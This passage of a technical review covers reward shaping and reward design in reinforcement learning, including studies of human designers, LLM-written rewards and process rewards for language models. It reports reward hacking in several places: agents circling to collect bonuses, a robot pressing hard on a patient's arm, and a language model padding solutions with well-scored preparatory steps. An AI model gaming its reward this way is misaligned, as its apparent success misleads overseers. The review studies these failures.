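The evidence on overfitting is weaker. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier attempt averaged at least four more fed steps per episode. The analysis covered the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid with food and water in neighbouring corners. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure.

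A single win with one algorithm is an easy criterion to meet. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged performance over the three algorithms, the count fell to 11 of 24, or 46%. Neither measure includes the participant's own algorithm and settings, so neither tests the first half of the definition, that the final reward was better where its designer had tested it. Someone who simply chose a worse reward would also count as overfitting. Participants could win a $10 bonus if an agent trained with their own reward, algorithm and settings performed well, which gave them no incentive to make the reward work with another algorithm.

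The finding about invalid rewards doesn't have these problems, because it comes from comparing optimal policies and involves no training. But it is still based on one small task and a one-hour session with mostly student participants. An engineer with months to work on a reward might catch such mistakes, or might make more of them if the reward had twenty terms.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. Sorg made much the same distinction in 2011 between the designer's reward and the agent's reward. If a paper reports both rewards, another team could tune the second for its own algorithm and still compare results on the first.

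### Later studies of practitioners

No direct replication of either audit seems to exist as of December 2026. The closest follow-up is *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which Booth and Knox co-authored. In that study, 11 practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and tried to pick the one that would train the better agent. The functions came from Booth's participants and were sometimes rescaled or shifted. When the practitioners had only the functions and a ranked set of 12 example trajectories, they were right 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing.

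Muslimani and colleagues then added a score, again Kendall's tau, for how well each reward function agreed with the ranking of the trajectories. With four trajectories there are six pairs, so a reward function that orders five of them correctly scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In unending tasks, potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the trajectories have the same starting conditions. With the score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time. The study confirms that people find it hard to predict what a reward function will do, at least for pairs of reward functions that the experimenters had partly chosen to be misleading. But the ranking came from the task's true performance measure, so the score was based on better information than a real expert might provide.

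Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) is closer to practice because its 11 practitioners set the weights of eight reward terms from scratch in a more complex environment. It tests whether the score helps them, but doesn't measure how often practitioners write bad rewards without it.

Developers have begun to use language models to design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for systems that propose a reward, train an agent and revise the reward. Only four clearly helped across the tasks and methods it tried. The paper suggests that people's intuitions about revising rewards may be as unreliable in an automated system as when they write rewards by hand.

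## 2022 to 2026: whether shaping speeds up learning

Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that made the wrong policy optimal. Potential-based shaping rules out that mistake, but it may not make an agent learn faster than the task reward alone, and may even slow it down. Since 2022, theorists have proved that a rough guess about the value of each state can greatly reduce how much an agent needs to explore. Results from experiments with neural networks have been more mixed, and often depend on details that don't change the optimal policy.

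### Ruling out parts of a task

An agent with no prior knowledge may have to visit every state at least once, whatever exploration method it uses. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved that a guess about state values can let it avoid many of these visits.

They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and plans with it. UCBVI adds a bonus to the value of each action that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Rarely tried actions therefore look better than they are, and the agent keeps trying them until it has enough data to estimate their value accurately.

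In the modified version, the designer supplies a guess $\tilde V(s)$ and a factor $\beta$ of at least 1, such that

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

for every state. The guess itself can be too low, provided that $\beta$ times the guess isn't. The algorithm uses it in two ways. It scales the bonus to the guess rather than to the length of the episode, and it never lets the estimated value of a state rise above $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

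Suppose an agent stands at a junction with ten steps left. The goal is three moves to the left and earns 1 for every step the agent spends there, so going left is worth 7. If the agent moves one cell to the right first, it reaches the goal two steps later and earns 5. Suppose also that the designer's guess of these values is exact. With $\beta = 1.2$, the cap on the right-hand cell is 6, which is less than 7, so the agent soon stops going there and never explores the cells beyond it. With $\beta = 1.5$, the cap is 7.5, so the agent can't rule the cell out. But it can rule out the next cell to the right, which is worth 3 and has a cap of 4.5, because turning back is worth 5.

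Gupta and colleagues measured learning speed by regret, the total return that the agent loses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of the bound for ordinary UCBVI is $H^2\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With the guess, it becomes

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

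where $S_{\text{remain}}$ contains the states that the guess can't rule out. If half the states remain and $\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ is a quarter of $H$, this term falls to about 18% of its former size. The agent would then need about 1/32 as many episodes to bring the term down to the same average loss per episode. A second term covers the cost of ruling states out, and it grows only logarithmically with $T$.

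Their simulations fit this account. The guess helped most in a maze with two corridors, where the agent could ignore the one without the goal. In a maze with a single corridor, there was little to rule out, and the gain was much smaller. However, they made each guess by multiplying the true values by random factors, which required solving the maze first.

This algorithm uses the guess in an exploration bonus and a cap on the estimates, which are both parts of the learner, and never in the reward. The theorem therefore shows how much the information in a good potential can help, but not that an agent can extract that information from a shaping reward $F$. Gupta and colleagues also remark that practitioners rarely use shaping that preserves the optimal policy, and mostly rely on hand-made rewards without a guarantee.

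### Potentials from recorded behaviour

In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) proved a regret bound for a model-free agent that learns Q-values, explores optimistically and uses potential-based shaping. The bound is lower than without shaping. Each state's potential is an upper bound on its value, which they calculate from recordings of other agents or people doing the task.

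Recordings can mislead if the demonstrator reacted to something that the learner can't see. In one example, a robot walks down a hallway and has to choose the right step size to keep its balance. The true value of a state is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable, so a good potential would add 0.5 to its reward for regaining its balance. One demonstrator can sense the right step size and always recovers. From those recordings, standard methods estimate a value of 10 for both states. Another demonstrator always picks the wrong size when unstable, and the estimates from those recordings are −23 for unstable and −42 for stable. A potential based on them would penalise the robot by 19 for regaining its balance. The best policy would still be the same, but the robot would have to learn it despite that penalty.

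Li and colleagues therefore use the value estimated from the recordings only for the share of the time that the demonstrator took an action, and assume the best possible outcome for the rest. If the demonstrator took an action 70% of the time, its estimated value is 4 and the best possible outcome is worth 9, the bound is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. The potential of a state is the highest such bound among its actions. With several demonstrators, they use the lowest of the resulting potentials, since each is a valid upper bound. The drawback is that rarely taken actions get bounds close to the maximum, which give the agent little guidance.

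### Rewards that make good actions stand out

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) took the intended policy as given and looked for the reward function that would let an agent learn it fastest. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell. The intended policy was optimal under only 5,000 of these, and Q-learning agents trained on those 5,000 learned it at very different speeds.

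Two properties of a reward seemed to affect learning speed. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The other is the subjective discount, the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal. When the subjective discount is low, the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead, much as it can with a short reward horizon.

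They then wrote a linear program that finds rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize the action gap, both at the task's discount factor and at a lower one. For the grid, the textbook rewards were −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program replaced them with −0.022, 0.612 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was correct 88,364 times with the new rewards, compared with 83,666 times with the textbook ones.

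Sowerby and colleagues drew three pieces of advice from such experiments. The first is to penalise steps, as Koenig and Simmons had also found. On a chain of 60 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, a goal reward of 1 has a discounted value of only $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.0485, from the far end. A wasted step there delays the goal by one step and reduces that value by 5%, or about 0.0024. With a penalty of −1 per step instead, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the journey, which lowers the return by about 0.0485. The difference in value between a useful step and a wasted one is therefore twenty times larger, which makes them easier for the agent to tell apart.

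The second is to make subgoal rewards rise towards the goal. In the experiment, every third state of the chain was a subgoal, and all other states had a reward of −1. When every subgoal had the same reward of −0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals, but it learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose along the chain.

The third recommendation is to use dense rewards only with care. The linear program's best reward for the chain had a different value in every state, all negative before the goal so that the agent had no reason to linger. This reward had a subjective discount of 0.21, compared with 0.92 for the step penalty. But another dense reward with the same optimal policy and an action gap near zero did much worse.

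Potential-based shaping can't widen the action gap, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. It can reduce the subjective discount, and reduces it to zero if $\Phi = V^*$. The linear program can widen the gap and reduce the discount, but it needs the intended policy and the transition probabilities as inputs. A designer who already has those doesn't need to train an agent, so the advice is more useful than the program.

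### A running humanoid

Robots usually learn with policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly. These make an action more likely if its return exceeds a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return from that state. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potential-based shaping has the same effect in these algorithms as using $\Phi$ as the baseline.

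But PPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, already learns a baseline with a second neural network, the critic. If the critic's estimate without shaping is $V$ and with shaping it has learned $V - \Phi$, the error that drives each update is

$$r + \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[V(s') - \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[V(s) - \Phi(s)\bigr] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Potential-based shaping can help PPO only while the critic is still learning, or if the critic can't represent the potential. Otherwise, the potentials cancel in the advantage estimate, so shaping doesn't change the update.

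In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping with PPO on a simulated MIT humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The robot had to run and turn at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. Its basic reward covered speed, smoothness and effort. They added three common shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs.

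Jeon and colleagues trained three groups of robots, ten times each, and compared them on the basic reward alone. The first group received these terms directly, as a reward on every step for being in a good posture, so a robot that stayed at exactly the right height kept collecting it. The second received them as potentials, which reward changes in posture, so the same robot would earn almost nothing from them. The third received only the basic reward.

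| Added reward | Variance of the final result across ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.025 |
| Direct | 1.905 |
| Potential-based | 0.946 |

The potential-based group learned only slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but its results were more consistent and much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential-based robots performed about equally well at every weight. With large direct rewards, the robots favored posture over running. The reward for staying upright hurt performance most, because a running body has to lean and sway.

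Even at the tuned weights, the direct reward affected how the robots ran. Robots trained with it kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height it rewarded. Robots trained with potential-based shaping ran with their bodies at 0.639 metres and earned more of the basic reward.

The guarantee did not strictly apply to this experiment, because Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula and used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this equals the correct formula plus the direct reward at 1% of its weight. That extra term was apparently too small to matter. They found that shaping made tuning easier on one simulated robot, but not that it sped up learning, which is the usual reason for recommending it.

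### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change the best policy or which states the designer prefers. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Müller and Kudenko, explains why the constant still affects learning.

Suppose every entry in a Q-table starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$. The first update moves an entry towards the shaped reward plus $\gamma Q_{\text{init}}$, so the entry rises only if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. A helpful potential should put the shaped rewards for good actions above this threshold and those for bad actions below it. If all the shaped rewards fall on the same side, the agent either abandons every action it tries or repeats the first one, regardless of which actions are good.

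To correct this, Müller and Kudenko add $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential, which raises the reward for each ordinary step by $b$. The right choice is

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

where $r$ is the task's usual reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a task reward of 0 and a table that starts at 1, $b$ is 0.05 and the designer subtracts 1 from every potential.

They tested this on a grid with no walls, using a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, they started the tables at −1, 0 or 1 and tried different constants with each starting value. Only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The agents made no progress with the other constants, even though the potential gave the correct direction to the goal.

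The correction causes a problem when episodes end. If every step has a task reward of −1 and the table starts at zero, $b$ is 1 and the designer must subtract 20 from the potential. Since terminal states must have a potential of zero, the agent then receives an extra 20 on the last step of an episode. This also happens when an episode reaches its time limit, wherever the agent is standing. In this version of the grid, the agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to the place where time had once run out.

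The constant $b$ also mattered for neural networks. In cart-pole, agents with $b$ at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping, and those with $b$ above zero scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, $b = 1$ gave the best results. The results probably differ because episodes end early for different reasons. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 1$, the last step earns an extra 100. In Mountain Car the episode ends early only if the car reaches the top of the hill, but in cart-pole it ends early when the agent fails.

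No constant gives every small improvement a positive shaping reward. For example, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a current potential of 0.5, a step has to raise the potential by more than 0.026 for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem by making the potential grow exponentially towards the goal.

### Potentials from a simpler task or from the agent itself

Canonaco and colleagues derived potentials from simplified versions of a task. For the Atari game Venture, in which the player explores a hall to find rooms with treasure, they removed the monsters and kept only the hall and its doors. This left about 107,000 states, few enough to solve the simplified game exactly, and they used the resulting values as the potential for the full game. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, they removed the cars.

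Each method was run ten times. Shaping helped less in Freeway than in Venture, where the agent with shaping beat every alternative by a wide margin, including one with a more elaborate network that learned from the screen. The comparison with the screen-based agent isn't equal, because the agents with shaping read the console's memory, and the designers had to know which numbers in it gave the player's position.

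Canonaco and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the long sequence of actions that Venture requires before any reward. The main obstacle may instead be distance from the reward. According to *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026), an agent that has to reach a target learns exponentially fast once its typical endpoint is close to the target, but the learning signal is exponentially weak when that endpoint is far away. On this account, a potential should help most when untrained behaviour ends up far from anything that earns a reward. Untrained behaviour in Venture does end up far from any reward, so results from that game can't show which explanation is right.

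Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, needed no knowledge of the task. They used the agent's current estimate of a state's value as its potential, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$\Phi(s) = \eta \max_a Q(s,a)$$

It may seem odd that an agent could learn faster from information it already has. For an algorithm that learns only state values, the error with this shaping is

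$$r + \gamma(1+\eta)V(s') - (1+\eta)V(s) = (1+\eta)\Bigl[\frac{r}{1+\eta} + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\Bigr]$$

This is the error of an ordinary learner with smaller rewards and a higher learning rate. With $\eta = 2$, the rewards are a third as large and the learning rate is three times as high. A designer could make both changes without shaping.

In Q-learning, the shaping also shrinks the action values without shrinking the gap between them, which may make it easier for a network to tell the actions apart. If two actions are worth 9 and 8.7, then with $\eta = 2$ their values settle at 3 and 2.7. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the values settle if $\eta$ is between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 with $\gamma = 0.99$. In a small grid, the values still settled with $\eta$ at about three times the upper limit, and in roughly 20% fewer steps. The Atari experiments used $\eta$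 from 0.5 to 10, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The experiment covered 40 Atari games, with five training runs for each value of $\eta$. In each game, the best of six non-zero values was compared with no shaping. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. This comparison favours shaping because it sets the best of six results against a single one. If $\eta$ made no difference, the unshaped agent would come first in about one game in seven, or 5.7 of the 40. Comparing single values of $\eta$ across all the games gives better evidence. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and $\eta = 2$ did best overall.

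Shaping also helped in a simulated pendulum task, but it produced no significant gain in the more complex Humanoid task. Adamczyk and colleagues' algorithm keeps two copies of its network, one that changes at every update and one that lags behind for stability. In Atari, shaping improved performance only when they calculated the potential from the fast-changing copy, the opposite of what they had expected.

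In a grid experiment in *RECREG* (2026), another automatic potential made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. A second kind of potential-based shaping improved stability and led the agent to the optimal policy.

### 160 runs in MiniGrid

In a November 2026 study, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured several of these effects using PPO with one set of settings. The study consists of 160 training runs in MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks, with ten runs for each of 16 combinations of task, view and reward. They published their planned main comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiments, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

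The harder task is the nine-by-nine grid with a line of lava that has one gap. Stepping into the lava ends the episode without a reward. The easier task has a wall instead of lava. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells around it. Reaching the goal earns it a task reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly it gets there.

Both potentials were the negative of the remaining distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, so they rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training.

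| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views ($p = 0.014$ and $0.010$). Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the wide view ($p = 0.0499$) and clearer with the narrow one ($p = 0.007$). The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit in any setting, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the narrow view ($p = 0.002$).

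The unshaped agents' failures suggest why the shortest-path potential helped. After about the first 100,000 steps, these agents seldom died in the lava. They mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they had not crossed the line. They couldn't find the gap, whereas the shortest-path potential led shaped agents straight through it. On the wall task, unshaped agents already succeeded most of the time, which left little for any potential to improve.

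The 20 runs that never learned also used the straight-line distance, but they rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal without penalizing it for moving away. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating this forever is worth about 2 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal under the straight-line potential, and almost every episode ended in a loop.

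### A reward for stepping into lava

On the lava task, potential-based shaping had the side effect of rewarding any step that ended the episode, because terminal states have a potential of zero and all other states had a negative potential. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earned a shaping reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only 0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

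Over a whole episode, this bonus gives an agent no advantage for dying. An agent that dies and one that reaches the goal both collect a discounted shaping total of 1, and only the one that reaches the goal gets the task reward. An untrained agent hasn't learned this yet, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar correctly predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

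| Added reward | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

Agents with the shortest-path potential received the bonus for ending an episode too, but died less often, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. The straight-line potential also rewards an agent for approaching lava that lies between the agent and the goal.

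They tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. The change made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. Lowering a cell's potential penalises the agent for entering it, but the same formula also adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping from there into the lava. In simulation, early deaths only waste training time, but on a real robot they would be a reason to avoid such a potential even if it eventually led to the right policy.

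### The runs that never learned

The shortest-path potential also failed in 3 of its 10 runs on the wall task with the narrow view, and nobody has explained why. The agents in those runs never learned the task, and in almost every episode they went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs did well, and all ten unshaped runs learned the task.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the part of the shaping reward that doesn't depend on progress. Besides the change in potential, the agent earns $(\gamma - 1)\,\Phi(s')$ at each step, which is positive when the potential is negative. At the start, where the potential is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent earns 0.01 for every step it stands still or turns around. This adds up to 3.24 over a full episode of 324 steps. Discounting reduces that to 0.96, slightly less than the shaping total for reaching the goal, so waiting is never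 the best policy.

PPO, however, learns from rewards over short stretches, and in this experiment the software also rescaled the rewards during training. In the failed runs, the agent collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward when an episode timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when it reached the goal.

A test of this idea added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the small reward for waiting into a small penalty. Timed-out episodes now earned less than successful ones, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. The constant also reduced the reward for the final step into the goal by about 0.92, almost as much as the task reward itself, and half of the runs had made almost no progress after 500,000 steps.

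The term $(\gamma-1)\Phi$ therefore can't explain the loops by itself. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes but tested neither. Rescaling the rewards may have distorted the shaping, or the critic may have been unable to learn $V - \Phi$ because the potential came from a map of the whole grid and the critic's input covered only 25 cells.

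## 2023 to 2026: rewards written or learned by language models

A designer who shapes a reward by hand guesses which bonus or potential will help, trains an agent and tries again. Since 2023, large language models have taken over part of this work by writing reward functions for other agents. Developers also train language models themselves by reinforcement learning, but helpfulness has no built-in score as an Atari game does. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a significant part of modern research in the field is about extracting effective rewards from feedback.

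### Eureka and its successors

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to automate the cycle. They gave the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and it wrote 16 reward functions in Python. For a robot hand that had to turn an object, one function rewarded approaching the target orientation and keeping the fingertips close to the object, and penalized spinning the object too fast.

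The system trained an agent on each reward and scored the agent with a separate fitness function from the benchmark. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward and a summary of how the fitness and each reward term had changed during training. GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions, which could change the weights or formulas or add new terms. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced up to 400 candidate rewards per task. Singh, Lewis and Barto had defined the same search in 2009, except that their fitness function scored the agent over its whole lifetime rather than scoring the trained policy.

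Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52% across all the tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of candidate rewards and score them with the same fitness function that later measured its success.

Eureka's rewards can take any form, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. Eureka's only protection against a harmful reward is its fitness test, which can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems using equal amounts of agent training. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards rather than only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. On the fourth, a set of humanoid robot tasks, it did worse than the system from *RDA* (2026), which revises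 rewards by analysing images of the agent's behaviour instead of reward statistics.

Two of the paper's authors also watched and rated the trained robots. Of 67 policies for the humanoid tasks, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A better search for training rewards would not fix these problems, because they come from how success is measured.

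### Diagnosing a bad reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why rewards written by language models fail in sparse-reward tasks with clear subgoals, such as fetching a key and opening a door. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, an agent trained on it for 500 episodes, and the system used simple rules to detect problems. For example, if the agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, the system warned the language model that the agent might be collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. The language model could revise its reward up to three times before the full training run.

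The table gives the success rate over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First reward written | Revised reward | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

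One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps earned as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Other reward functions contained errors about the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

The gains came partly from better instructions. When Wang and colleagues removed the diagnoses and the general list of common mistakes, revision reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. They also gave three language models full instructions from the start and compared each model's first reward with its revised one on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

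The diagnosis can also be harmful. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has no success criterion, so its recorded success rate was always zero and the system warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The agent ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the default reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee policy invariance.

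### Potentials from language and vision-language models

A language model's judgement can instead supply the potential. In Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the judge is a small vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. It sees two images of a robot at work and says which is closer to the goal. From many such answers, a second network learns a score $r(s)$ for each state, and the potential is

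$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma\bigl(r(s)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Terminal states have a potential of zero. The potential keeps changing as new answers arrive, and the program recomputes all stored shaping rewards after each change. This keeps them in the potential-based form, so mistakes by the judge can slow the agent down but can't make a wrong policy optimal.

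The judge's accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven robot tasks, where always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Agents with this shaping still learned faster than agents with the sparse reward alone, but only slightly in the two tasks where the judge did no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly as a reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

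They also replaced the judge with one whose accuracy they could set. Even when every answer it gave was wrong, agents started more slowly than those without shaping but eventually did better. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent explore more, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a language model that divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal $g$ from 0 to 1. The score becomes a potential:

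$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

They claim that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. This is true only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent picks up a key, which raises its score for that subgoal from 0 to 1 and earns it a reward of 1. The next subgoal is to open a door, and its score for that is 0.2. On the following step, the formula subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so the agent keeps the other 0.8. An agent can therefore gain reward by completing a useless subgoal that the language model proposes.

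Using the new subgoal $g'$ in the first term would restore the cancellation:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$$

Their numerical check couldn't expose the problem because it used a three-state task with no changing subgoals. Their training experiment didn't test the shaping either. They switched the shaping off because scoring two states per step with their language model would have taken weeks.

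### How a language model receives a reward

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends with the response. Training usually has no discounting. The reward often arrives only at the end, and developers get it in several ways:

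- A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, scores the response. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, so scores of 2 and 1 imply a preference for A 73% of the time.
- A program checks the answer, by comparing it with a known solution in mathematics or by running tests on code.
- Another language model grades the response against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

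*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that an automatic check doesn't determine what else to reward, such as style, consistency or length.

Policy invariance is easy to check in this setting. Potential-based rewards add up to the final potential minus the prompt's potential. If the final potential is zero, every response to the same prompt gets the same added total, so the ranking of responses can't change. The ranking can change if the added total differs between responses. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on controlling the software around a language model, proves policy invariance for its own setting, but its experiments set all the potentials to zero and reward only the final result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on the whole history, under the usual conditions.

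This guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Canonaco and colleagues proved that a potential acts only as a baseline in policy-gradient training. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) shows that adding a quantity that depends only on the preceding text also doesn't change the expected update for language models.

### Spreading the final score over tokens

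*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score among the tokens of the response in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to an internal calculation. If a response scores 2 and a token has 30% of the attention, that token earns 0.6.

They present this as potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the final score times the share of attention on the tokens so far. But the score and the shares both depend on the finished response, so the potential can't be computed from the text so far. The potential also ends at the full score rather than zero.

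The ranking of whole responses still does not change because, without discounting, the tokens' shares add up to the final score. The total stays the same if the shares replace that score and doubles if they are added to it. *Robusta* relied on the same exception to the 1999 theorem. Doubling would matter if the reward also included a penalty for drifting from the original model, as it usually does, so Chan and colleagues kept the total constant in their experiments.

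A learner can still get misleading feedback about individual tokens. Suppose a response is half finished. One ending would bring the final score to 1, with 80% of the attention on the second half, so its tokens would earn 0.8 in total. A better ending would bring the score to 2, with only 20% of the attention on the second half, so its tokens would earn 0.4 and the other 1.6 would go to tokens the model has already written. Algorithms such as PPO credit a token only with rewards from that token onward, so they could favour the worse ending.

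This did no obvious harm in the experiments, which measured the average reward during training:

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | Score spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly brought most of the gain, although it did not indicate which tokens mattered. For summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. *SCAR* (2025) describes attention as a heuristic proxy for importance and instead divides the score using Shapley values, a game-theory method that measures how much each piece of text contributes.

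### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives the learner more feedback than a check of the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one version, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. Adding up such scores doesn't preserve the optimal policy, because the total depends on the number of steps. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. If the scores are positive, a model can raise its total by adding steps.

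In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step scores made training collapse almost immediately. The model learned to write preparatory thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 2. Adding five harmless introductory steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 6.5.

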